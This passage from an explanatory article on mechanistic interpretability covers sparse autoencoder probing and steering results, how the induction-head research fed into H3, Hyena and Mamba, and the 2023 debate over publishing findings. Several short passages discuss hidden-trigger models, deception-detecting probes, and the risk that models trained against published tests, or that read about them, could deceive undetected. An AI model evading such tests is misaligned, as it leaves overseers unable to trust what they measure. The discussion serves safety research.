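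Some apparent successes depended on comparison with a weak baseline. When autoencoder probes could use every token in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last one, the autoencoder probes performed better on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

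### Comparisons with prompting

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to steer a model, by fixing a feature at a high value while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods on two versions of Gemma 2. Each test used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the descriptions of existing autoencoder features. A language model gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

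Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders did worse than a basic method that subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the difference to the model's activations. They also did worse than this method at detecting concepts. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the methods that learn from labelled examples received up to 144 per concept and the autoencoders received none. But anyone with a concept in mind can have a language model write such examples for a fraction of a cent each.

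Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the features' descriptions were poor. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. This shows that the earlier test had underrated the features. However, the new method needs labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary, and it keeps only the features that best match a tag, so it can't steer towards every concept a user might choose.

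Another large gap appeared when researchers tried to control which language a model writes in. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that subtracting averages scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two versions changed different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

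### Where autoencoders did better

The clearest practical success came from a 2024 project in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from using regular expressions (compact search patterns) in the code it wrote. Kantamneni and colleagues note that removing autoencoder features did this better than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. The DeepMind team considered such successes niche, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an autoencoder can easily capture.

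Autoencoders also helped researchers find mistakes in their data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before comparing the autoencoder with a linear probe. The probe performed better, but the autoencoder had helped improve it by exposing the problem in the data.

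Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to conflict with the labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They checked 1,000 of the sentences by a vote of three language models, which classified 25% of the labels as wrong. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe. But the ordinary probe could also have led the team to the bad labels, and applying a probe to general text revealed another dataset's quirks just as well.

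These cases suggest that autoencoders might have an advantage when auditors don't know what to look for. A probe or a prompt requires someone to name the target, so a comparison on known targets favors these simpler methods. An autoencoder produces a list of features without a specified target, and an auditor could find something unexpected in it. The clue in the replicated hidden-objective model turned up this way, though the researchers who noticed it already knew the objective.

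The main claim of the 2023 argument has not been tested, because autoencoders have only partly undone superposition. The same could be said after any number of disappointing results, so a fairer test is whether better autoencoders are more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. DeepMind's team concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field soon, and made research on them a lower priority.

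### Segerie's second look

Segerie changed his mind in the other direction, apparently just before these comparisons came out. Around the end of 2024, in a comment reviewing his own essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he wrote that he had been "genuinely surprised" by how well sparse autoencoders worked, because friends had tried the idea without success. He now thought he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features, and put the chance that he had been right between 30% and 70%.

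He still had doubts about feasibility. The autoencoders he had in mind captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activations, and he expected a model rebuilt from them to perform very poorly. Some features might span several layers, and others might be beyond human understanding. Cost was also a problem, since Anthropic had applied the method to its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, but not to the larger Opus.

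He was more confident in his doubts about safety. He expected that if researchers trained an autoencoder on a model with a hidden trigger, using only text without the trigger, no feature for deception would appear. He also stood by his objection that no feature is dangerous in itself. He could not name a mechanistic technique that performed a practical task on a realistic model better than older methods, and the 2025 comparisons mostly supported him on that point. The techniques that had raised his hopes for controlling models included simple probes, which need no dictionary of features.

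### What researchers use now

No single method had replaced sparse autoencoders by late 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe many modified versions, some of which change how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold that each feature must pass to be active.

Other versions change what counts as a feature. Matryoshka autoencoders learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries. They partly address a fault called absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs because a narrower feature already covers them. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on a sentence about lions if there is a separate lion feature. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an inactive feature that the information is absent. Temporal autoencoders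 are designed to find features that persist over a stretch of text, and manifold methods are designed to find curved shapes where ordinary autoencoders find only separate directions.

Some researchers use transcoders instead, as Anthropic did for its attribution graphs, and others have gone back to using neurons. Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that language model circuits are sparse when described in terms of individual neurons. If that holds widely, superposition may have been less of an obstacle to finding circuits than Anthropic thought in 2022.

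For practical work, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying simpler methods before an autoencoder. They suggest starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers know what they want to detect, and first trying to add a direction to the model's activations when they want to control its output. They consider an autoencoder more attractive when researchers want to explore, or to study many questions about the same model with one set of features.

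Research on the autoencoders themselves now also includes stronger comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests a modified design on four text-classification tasks. It compares this design with the standard one, with probes on the model's full activations, and with probes on 20 features chosen at random.

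## Whether understanding models speeds up AI progress

Most critics feared that interpretability would achieve too little, but some worried that if it succeeded, companies would use the new knowledge to build more powerful models. Safety researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality.

### Three ways it could happen

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out three routes in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023):

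1. **Direct insight:** an attempt to make a network easier to interpret also makes it more capable or efficient.
2. **Motivation:** a finding about existing models gives someone else the idea for a better design.
3. **Faster development:** interpretability tools shorten the cycle of training and testing. For example, a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it.

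Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no interpretability insight that had directly improved a model. The nearest case was Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, which made neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. They also knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that the study of induction heads had been a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan gave no specific example of faster development, and noted that most past advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error rather than detailed knowledge of what networks do.

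They didn't find this record very reassuring. They thought interpretability's potential benefit to capabilities was probably proportional to its benefit to safety, so a field that had not yet helped with either might later help with both. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect. For instance, a breakthrough on superposition might cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They thought this was less likely if the solution was a form of sparse coding, which is the kind of solution sparse autoencoders later provided.

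### Whether safety and capability gains grow together

Lucius Bushnaq also thought that people's ability to align or improve a network grows roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. He believed alignment would probably require enough understanding to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected anyone who could do this to find large improvements, because people had arrived at current architectures mostly by guesswork and he saw little sign that these were close to the limits of the available hardware and data.

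On this view, interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety because it wasn't yet any good. Bushnaq compared it to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. He doubted that researchers could tell in advance which findings would mainly help safety.

Interpretability research isn't necessarily harmful even if every advance in understanding adds to safety and capabilities in the same ratio. That depends on how the ratio compares with that of other AI research. Nanda also expected the two benefits to be correlated, but thought interpretability was far better on balance than most work on capabilities.

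Casper disagreed that understanding models speeds up AI progress. He wrote that in most existing examples, more interpretable models are less capable. Disentangling a network's representations, dividing it into modules or forcing information through a bottleneck makes it easier to interpret but tends to harm its performance. He allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models and some architectures. Anthropic's toy networks fit his pattern, since they stored fewer features once the team removed superposition. Casper also suspected that mechanistic interpretability mattered little to engineers for any purpose, while training on human feedback was already changing the world.

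Casper and Bushnaq were partly talking about different things. Casper's examples involve altering a network so that people can read it, which makes it perform worse. Bushnaq was talking about what people learn from a network and then use elsewhere. That knowledge could improve the next model even if making a network readable always made that network worse.

The argument continued in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about one of the two papers. One commenter reasoned that alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so a finding that could serve either purpose will mostly serve capabilities. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are already many, while a first workable approach to a hard problem could be very valuable. The reply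 is sound, but it supports interpretability research only if that research gives alignment researchers something they lack.

### How a recall test led to H3

The forum post was about H3, an alternative to attention that researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in December 2022. In a transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with N², the square of the number of tokens. A state-space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it at each token:

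xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned. During training, the whole text is available at once, so a computer can calculate all the outputs in a number of operations that grows with N log N.

The difference is large for long texts. Going from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 multiplies N² by 16 but N log N by only about 4.7, because N grows by a factor of 4 while log₂ N rises from 11 to 13, and 4 × 13/11 ≈ 4.7. The proportional reduction in compute is smaller for a whole model, since the compute used by other parts, such as the MLPs, grows in proportion to N in both designs.

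State-space models did well on audio and other continuous signals but worse than transformers on language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drawing on the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They tested small models on two artificial tasks that require the same skill. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears twice in a string of symbols, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then a letter, and must give the number paired with that letter, which is 2 for "a".

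| Two-layer model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed H3 to supply both by combining two state-space models with multiplication:

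output = Q × SSM₂(SSM₁(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, as in attention. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". The part of the layer that handles "a" works as follows:

1. SSM₁ delays its input by one step. When the layer reaches 3, SSM₁ indicates that the previous token was "a".
2. The layer multiplies this signal by the current token, which lets the 3 through. After any other letter the signal would be zero, and nothing would pass.
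3. SSM₂ stores the 3 and keeps producing it.
4. The layer multiplies the stored value by a signal that is zero unless the current token is "a". The 3 therefore comes out only when "a" returns.

The resemblance to an induction head, which also relies on a record of the previous token, is close.

The redesign helped on real text too. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. At about 125 million parameters, the two earlier state-space models scored 24.0 and 24.9, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid that used H3 in most layers and attention in two scored 19.6, better than the transformer. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

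Another result from the same experiment makes the redesign look less important. A hybrid of two attention layers and the old Gated State Spaces layers had a perplexity of 19.8. Replacing the old layers with H3 improved perplexity by 3.0 points in a model without attention, but by only 0.2 in a hybrid. The model made only of H3 layers was also weak at answering questions without examples. It averaged 40.4 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, against 53.9 for the H3 hybrid and 50.1 for OPT, a transformer of the same size.

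### Hyena and Mamba

Two successors followed within a year, and Tri Dao, an author of the H3 paper, worked on both. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hyena, which replaced H3's state-space models with long learned filters and allowed more rounds of multiplication. The paper cited the study by Olsson and colleagues as part of the evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do, which motivated the search for an alternative that needed less computation. It also took its tests from interpretability research and made them harder, with larger vocabularies, longer sequences and extra tasks such as counting. Hyena still answered correctly 97.2% of the time on associative recall with 131,000 tokens.

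At 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training compute. On short texts it was slower than a highly optimised version of attention, but it became faster between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and was about 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Poli and colleagues also noticed that these small tests ranked designs in the same order as a large collection of real text did. If that holds generally, a developer can reject a poor design after training a two-layer model instead of a full language model. The recall tests would then speed up development as well as motivate it.

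Mamba came in December 2023. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that earlier state-space models failed because they applied the same update at every token and so couldn't choose what to remember. They illustrated this with the induction-head task and with selective copying, in which the tokens to be copied appear at irregular intervals among irrelevant ones. Their solution was to let the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case it becomes

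hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where hₜ is the state, xₜ is the current input and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from that input. When gₜ is near 0, the model ignores the token, as it might ignore "um" in a transcript. When gₜ is near 1, it discards the old state and keeps the new token. With the rest of the network unchanged, selection raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%.

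On the induction-head task, Gu and Dao trained Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens and found that it still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. No other design they tested could handle sequences more than twice the training length, although memory limits kept them from testing attention beyond 16,384 tokens. The task suits Mamba because the model has to remember only one token. Mamba's fixed-size state can't store an arbitrarily long passage for copying, whereas attention keeps the whole text available.

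Mamba also did well on language. A version with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on standard benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a Pythia transformer of the same size and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as similar transformers.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

All three papers cite the induction-head study and use a version of its task. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also quotes the Hyena paper's statement that the work "would not have been possible without" mechanistic research on transformers, among other things. That sentence isn't in the acknowledgements of the Hyena paper's April 2023 draft, and authors tend to be generous with credit in acknowledgements anyway.

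Similar designs would probably have appeared without interpretability. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of associative recall as a test in research on recurrent networks back to 2014, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. H3's multiplications come from linear attention, an approximation of attention that requires less computation and that others had proposed by 2020. Gu and Dao describe the gates of older recurrent networks as a special case of Mamba's selection. Many researchers were already trying, for commercial reasons, to avoid the quadratic growth of attention's computation with input length.

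Designers could try countless toy tasks, and the induction-head study by Olsson and colleagues gave evidence that recall mattered to real language models. That seems to have given designers a reason to take the recall test seriously. It probably saved some time, though nobody knows how much.

H3, which Fu and colleagues had built to pass an associative recall test with ten symbols, later failed a much harder version. Arora and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on a test with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. At their best, attention models gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, Mamba 90.3%, Hyena 29.9% and H3 only 1.8%.

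The team then studied how Mamba does the task by corrupting a key in the text and restoring activations one place at a time. They found that Mamba connects keys with values mainly through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba failed the task without this component, which Gu and Dao had not emphasised. H3 also has a short convolution, SSM₁, and Poli and colleagues say that H3's designers added it because an earlier model did badly at associative recall. Mamba's block builds on H3's, so the recall test may have contributed more to Mamba than the later paper suggests. But Gu and Dao call the component a standard local convolution, and someone might well have included it even without the recall test.

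Chan thought interpretability deserved only a small share of the credit, and expressed this in terms of its Shapley value. This is a way of dividing credit that averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. A simple example shows why the share is so hard to pin down. Suppose H3 required expertise in state-space models and a reason to test recall:

- If either interpretability or the older research on recurrent networks could have supplied the reason, H3 would have appeared without interpretability. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the expertise and 1/6 for each of the other two.
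- If only interpretability could have supplied the reason, H3 would not have appeared without it. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the expertise and 1/2 for interpretability.

The paper could contain the same citations in both cases. The calculation also treats H3 as either appearing or not, but the more realistic question for anyone worried about AI timelines is how much sooner it appeared.

### Chan's change of mind

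In September 2023, Chan replied to the forum post that he did not think H3 should change people's views much. Other authors had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew no real advance had resulted, especially none that persisted as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat designs with more built-in structure. When someone asked for exceptions besides attention, the answer included residual connections and layer normalisation, both now standard parts of a transformer. Chan also warned against complacency, because so few advances last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

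He revised this view in March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper, and called this line of work the best argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. He and Nanda had earlier argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now thought that argument was substantially weaker. He had changed his mind much less about how much credit interpretability deserved. He pointed out that studying toy tasks was not new and that Gu and Dao had not used the specific measurements from the induction-head paper. He didn't know whether Mamba would prove important.

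### Hybrid models in 2026

Some of the largest open models have since adopted designs of this family, usually combined with attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that mixes Mamba and attention layers. When it reads 8,000 tokens and writes 64,000, it produces output 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other leading open models, with similar accuracy. A smaller related model runs up to 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). NVIDIA released two more hybrids in October (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*).

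Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an even larger model in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and about one in four uses full attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Chan's original expectation that such designs would not last at scale was therefore wrong, at least for open models.

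The layers that have done best are not always the ones with the closest link to induction heads. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares several designs of the same size. These are its results for models with a billion parameters, where lower is better:

| Design | Share of attention layers | Maths | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 0.622 | 0.492 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.662 | 0.524 | 0.969 |
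| Mamba-2 hybrid | 25% | 0.638 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 0.624 | 0.485 | 0.921 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 25% | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.914 |

Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, did worse than the transformer on all three measures, even as a hybrid. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, did better than the transformer on all three. Linear attention is older than the induction-head study, so Gated DeltaNet's success is weaker evidence that interpretability research advances AI capabilities than Mamba's success would be.

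The companies give engineering reasons for their choices. In its introduction, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* justifies the hybrid design by its smaller memory use and the reduced computation needed for attention, and doesn't mention interpretability. Moonshot AI presents Kimi Delta Attention as a way to improve how information flows along a sequence. These explanations are only weak evidence against an influence from interpretability, because a company describing a model in 2026 has little reason to explain how someone chose a test for small networks in 2022.

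### Other gains in efficiency

Some people thought that simpler findings about models' internals had helped more directly, especially by speeding up text generation. For example, language models often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. A model that keeps these tokens, called attention sinks, in memory can discard much of the text between them and the most recent tokens and still write fluently. A method called Deja Vu predicts which attention heads and neurons the model needs for the current token and skips the rest.

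Neither method requires reverse-engineering an algorithm, so they are better evidence that looking at activations can help engineers than that mechanistic interpretability does. People who only wanted to make models cheaper also had good reason to look at activations.

Arora and colleagues propose a more deliberate use, in which designers compare architectures by the mechanisms they learn as well as by their accuracy, since two designs can score about equally well on a small test but solve it in different ways. In their experiments, attention stored each association at the value's position in the text, while Mamba usually did not, and they cite theoretical work showing that Mamba's kind of retrieval has less capacity. A developer could use such a test to learn which design is likely to fail on longer texts before starting an expensive training run.

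## The 2023 exchange over publishing results

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, published in spring 2023, Nate Soares raised the question of who should see interpretability researchers' findings if understanding models can help people build stronger ones. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, had long praised the field in public and still supported it. He wrote the post mainly so that his praise would not hide the research's possible downsides.

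He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and he thought it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter strategically, researchers would find serious ways to improve capabilities before they had made AI safe, and that they would need to be working in private by then.

Soares wanted people from different organisations to form a network, share their results freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance the frontier of AI. He accepted that this would slow the research. He also thought anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with people who openly published ways to make AI more powerful, since those publications mattered much more.

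The post doesn't say how researchers would know when to stop publishing. One commenter suggested stopping as soon as it feels "like you're really getting somewhere". From then on, researchers would work only with people who had signed or at least promised non-disclosure, and would talk on a forum outside the public internet. That feeling is a vague signal, and it may come too late, because people often see what a finding was good for only years afterwards, when the early papers are already public.

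### Hobbhahn and Chan's rule

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan addressed the question on 21 April in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the post that also set out the three routes to capability gains. They began with the reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, and newcomers rarely see privately circulated documents. Publications help unknown researchers get jobs and organisations get grants. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they know strangers will read them. Interpretability suits academic journals and conferences better than most safety research because it is less speculative and overlaps with established fields.

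Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that publishing is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment. They thought capability gains were by far the most important risk, but listed three others:

- **Leaking the test.** If researchers publish their tools for detecting deception, companies may train models against them. The models would then pass those tests and might still deceive in ways nobody had thought to test for. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to keep some tests in reserve.
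- **Hype.** Discoveries about what happens inside networks are fascinating and may draw more people into AI. They considered this a small effect, and possibly a helpful one if it drew people away from capabilities research.
- **AI readers.** Future models may read about how they work and how people test them, and no filter on their training data will catch everything.

The last of these has partly come true, because GPT-5 could describe the indirect-object circuit from published accounts. That circuit is harmless, but a model could learn about a safety test the same way.

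Hobbhahn and Chan gave no single answer for the whole field. The decision about each result should depend on how much it helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities, and researchers should choose the audience accordingly. They called this differential publishing and described four kinds of audience:

| Where the result appears | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Private document | A few people whom the researchers trust to keep it confidential, usually not newcomers |
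| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but probably with a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue |
| arXiv, a public archive of research papers | Academics, most of whom don't count blog posts as research |
| A leading conference | A wider and more mixed group, whose recognition helps an academic career |

The order isn't strict, because a forum post that becomes popular on Twitter can reach more people than a conference paper, as happened with Nanda's study of modular addition.

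Whether a result is worth publishing can depend on who would read it. As a made-up example, suppose a forum post would reach 100 safety researchers and 50 other people, and a conference paper would reach another 20 safety researchers and 2,000 others. Let *a* be the average benefit when a safety researcher reads the result, and *c* the average harm when anyone else does. The forum post is worth publishing if 100*a* > 50*c*, or *c* < 2*a*. The conference paper is worth adding only if 20*a* > 2,000*c*, or *c* < *a*/100. If *c* is between these limits, the result is worth publishing on the forum but not at the conference.

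This calculation makes the venues look more separate than they are. Anyone can pass on a forum post, and a single company that makes good use of a finding may do as much harm as a thousand readers. The calculation also leaves out that some of the 2,000 may become safety researchers. But it shows how the rule could be useful even if every finding helps alignment and capabilities in the same proportion, as Hobbhahn and Chan thought likely, because researchers can still change who reads the finding.

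They advised caution by default, because nobody can take back something that is on the internet. They also warned against taking reassurance from past experience, because a few findings matter far more than the rest. Publishing five minor results safely is little evidence that publishing a major sixth one would be safe.

### Three kinds of result

Hobbhahn and Chan sorted findings roughly by how fundamental they are. A paper reporting another small circuit is at the safe end, since it mostly adds evidence for something people already believe. The rule allows the researchers to submit it to a conference.

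Whether to publish a probe that detects deception is a little harder to judge. Hobbhahn and Chan thought detection methods carried fairly low risk, since they rarely suggest a new way to design or train a network. But their worry about leaking the test applies most directly to this kind of result. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method but keep some of the examples used to check it private, so that a company that trained a model against the published probe would still face a test it had not seen.

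A general way to undo superposition is the most difficult case, because it could greatly benefit both alignment and capabilities. Under the rule, the researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. Their next step would depend on the solution. Hobbhahn and Chan were most worried about a fundamental insight into transformers that would reveal the overlapping features everywhere in a network. The sparse autoencoders that Anthropic described in October 2023 were less worrying by this standard, since a better dictionary of features doesn't in itself make a model cheaper to run.

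Hobbhahn and Chan also considered whether a dangerous result might be worth publishing anyway. If deception will eventually cause a catastrophe, and people can detect it only by understanding models' internals, slowing interpretability down could be worse than speeding AI up. And if companies are going to build more powerful models anyway, it may be better for the improvements to come from understanding than from scale and trial and error. They doubted that this second benefit would last, because others would soon modify the more readable designs by trial and error and make them less readable again.

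### Opinions of other researchers

Hobbhahn and Chan asked five other people for their views and published the answers. Richard Ngo thought people should publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He considered the danger such a low priority that he suspected objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to AI capabilities without weighing the consequences. He thought there were bigger problems even for someone who cared about such rules, such as the effective altruism movement's close ties to AI companies.

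Soares repeated his wish for a large interpretability community that shared its work internally and kept it from everyone else. He said this was what he would do with "magic coordination powers", acknowledging that nobody could organise it at the time.

Researchers at different organisations had no established way to exchange sensitive findings. Bushnaq, who expected real understanding to bring large capability gains, wanted people to start building one at once. He suggested vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least agreements based on honour, and feared that setting these up later would take time when there was least to spare.

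Casper questioned whether mechanistic interpretability was the right category, since any basic research on machine learning raises the same worry and different kinds of interpretability carry very different risks. He thought it might be especially important to publish methods that make a network more readable but somewhat reduce its performance. If a project was too risky to publish, he thought it was often better not to do it. He wanted people who did take on risky work to have no financial stake in the results.

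Nanda also cared more about which research people do than about where they publish it. He wanted a large field that included academics, many of whom would be excited about more capable models, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for such a field. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities without their learning anything about interpretability. He thought more indirect effects were too hard to trace and that trying to trace them would paralyse people. He was especially interested in using interpretability to improve training on human feedback. He expected this to help both capabilities and alignment, and considered it important to find out whether the approach works or only makes a model's failures harder to see.

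Nanda and Casper therefore thought that if a result was unsafe to publish, the researchers should probably have chosen another project. Soares and Bushnaq expected the most important alignment research to be unsafe to publish, so avoiding such projects would mean giving up the work they thought was needed. The disagreement is mainly about whether people can make AI safe without learning how to make it much more powerful. Nobody could settle that in 2023, because interpretability had not yet done much to make AI either safer or more powerful.

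There was little dispute about first projects done without a mentor. Nanda thought people working on them worried far too much about causing harm, and Hobbhahn and Chan gave them similar advice. Such a project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

### How few people work on the subject

In the first disagreement in the comments, one reader argued that publishing was bound to help safety more than capabilities, in relative terms, because far fewer people worked on interpretability. If a paper speeds up interpretability by 10% and capabilities by 0.1%, safety has advanced relative to capabilities. The reader added that anyone who wanted secrecy would need a strong argument that interpretability was unusually useful for capabilities, and saw no evidence that it was.

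Another reader found the evidence easy to imagine. This reader said that someone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would do a lot of interpretability research and want to hire Olah, whose articles were among the most widely used in machine learning courses. The first reader replied that courses often use material because it is interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from debugging advice and software libraries. The two discussed betting on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten pieces that good engineers recommended most. The first reader offered even odds that none would be. The second wanted odds of two to one, which suggests that this reader was not very confident of Olah's importance to engineers.

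The two readers were closer on how much publication norms matter. The second guessed that norms like those Hobbhahn and Chan proposed could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10% and the chance of human extinction by between 0.1% and 1%. The first agreed that the norms could have a substantial effect, but expected the damage to interpretability to outweigh the benefit.

An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that the two groups overlap. Colleagues there were already publishing many papers that the forum's readers would call capabilities research. If persuaded to try interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or prestigious, and would tend to choose topics that also helped capabilities. The academic still thought this would be an improvement, since they would publish something anyway. Another commenter warned against relying on prestige from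 people who work on capabilities, because they would give the most credit to whatever helped them most.

The Melbourne argument is stronger than a simple head count because it compares publishing with what the same people would otherwise do. Its weakness is that the effect on safety depends on which topics they would choose. A professor who moves from designing image classifiers to finding circuits in them has probably made things a little safer, but one who uses circuit research to design a better language model may have made things worse.

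### Anthropic's team and its employer

The reader who favoured publishing had also said that researchers who aren't trying to advance capabilities needn't worry much about side effects. The other reader objected that Anthropic, which at the time published more interpretability research than anyone else, had made no promise to stay out of the capabilities race. This led to an argument about whether to judge Anthropic's interpretability team separately from the company.

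One commenter saw no sign that the interpretability team was trying to make models more powerful, whatever the rest of Anthropic was doing. A sceptic had found that an organisation's incentives predicted people's behaviour more reliably than their team's stated aims, and guessed that the interpretability team was under considerable pressure to produce insights its colleagues could use. A third commenter thought the researchers probably chose their own topics, and that the company influenced them mainly through its culture and hiring. When pressed, the sceptic said that people want to do work that excites those around them, which at an AI company tends to be work that makes models more useful, and that this pressure was milder than orders from management.

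None of these commenters offered evidence from inside the company. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, divided the company's research in a way that fits either account. It put mechanistic interpretability under "alignment science", which tests whether models are really safe. It put work that makes models generally better in a separate category, which Anthropic said it generally didn't publish because it did not want to speed up progress. This policy limits how that work spreads outside the company, but it doesn't address the commenters' worry that insights from the interpretability team would reach Anthropic's own engineers.

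### Single insights or widely used tools

The best argument against secrecy came from a commenter called 1a3orn, replying to Soares. 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as a theory that somebody will complete with one big insight, which a small closed group might manage. But interpretability also produces tools, and tools improve through use. Early cars and guns went through many small changes before they became good. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, rewrote parts of it or corrected a line of its documentation.

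On this view, the goal is a standard package that lets anyone who trains a model look inside it. 1a3orn expected such a package to speed up capabilities as well, but suggested that a world where AI is six months further ahead after five years, and everyone can look into their models fairly easily and does, would be better than a slower world without the tools.

James Payor took the opposite view in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He thought people overestimated the benefit of publishing compared with sharing work inside a local group. He argued that interpretability helps people understand their networks better for a while, until someone uses that understanding to design or scale up a more complicated network. He admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, because it had also inspired people to look for better architectures,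 as with Hyena. He preferred to bring in good people through workshops with invited guests. When someone asked how a local group would work, he said that for lack of better ideas he mostly meant a single research group, and that he had no good answer for independent researchers.

Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were independent researchers, so a rule that kept results inside organisations would have shut them out. 1a3orn was counting on users like them to improve the tools.

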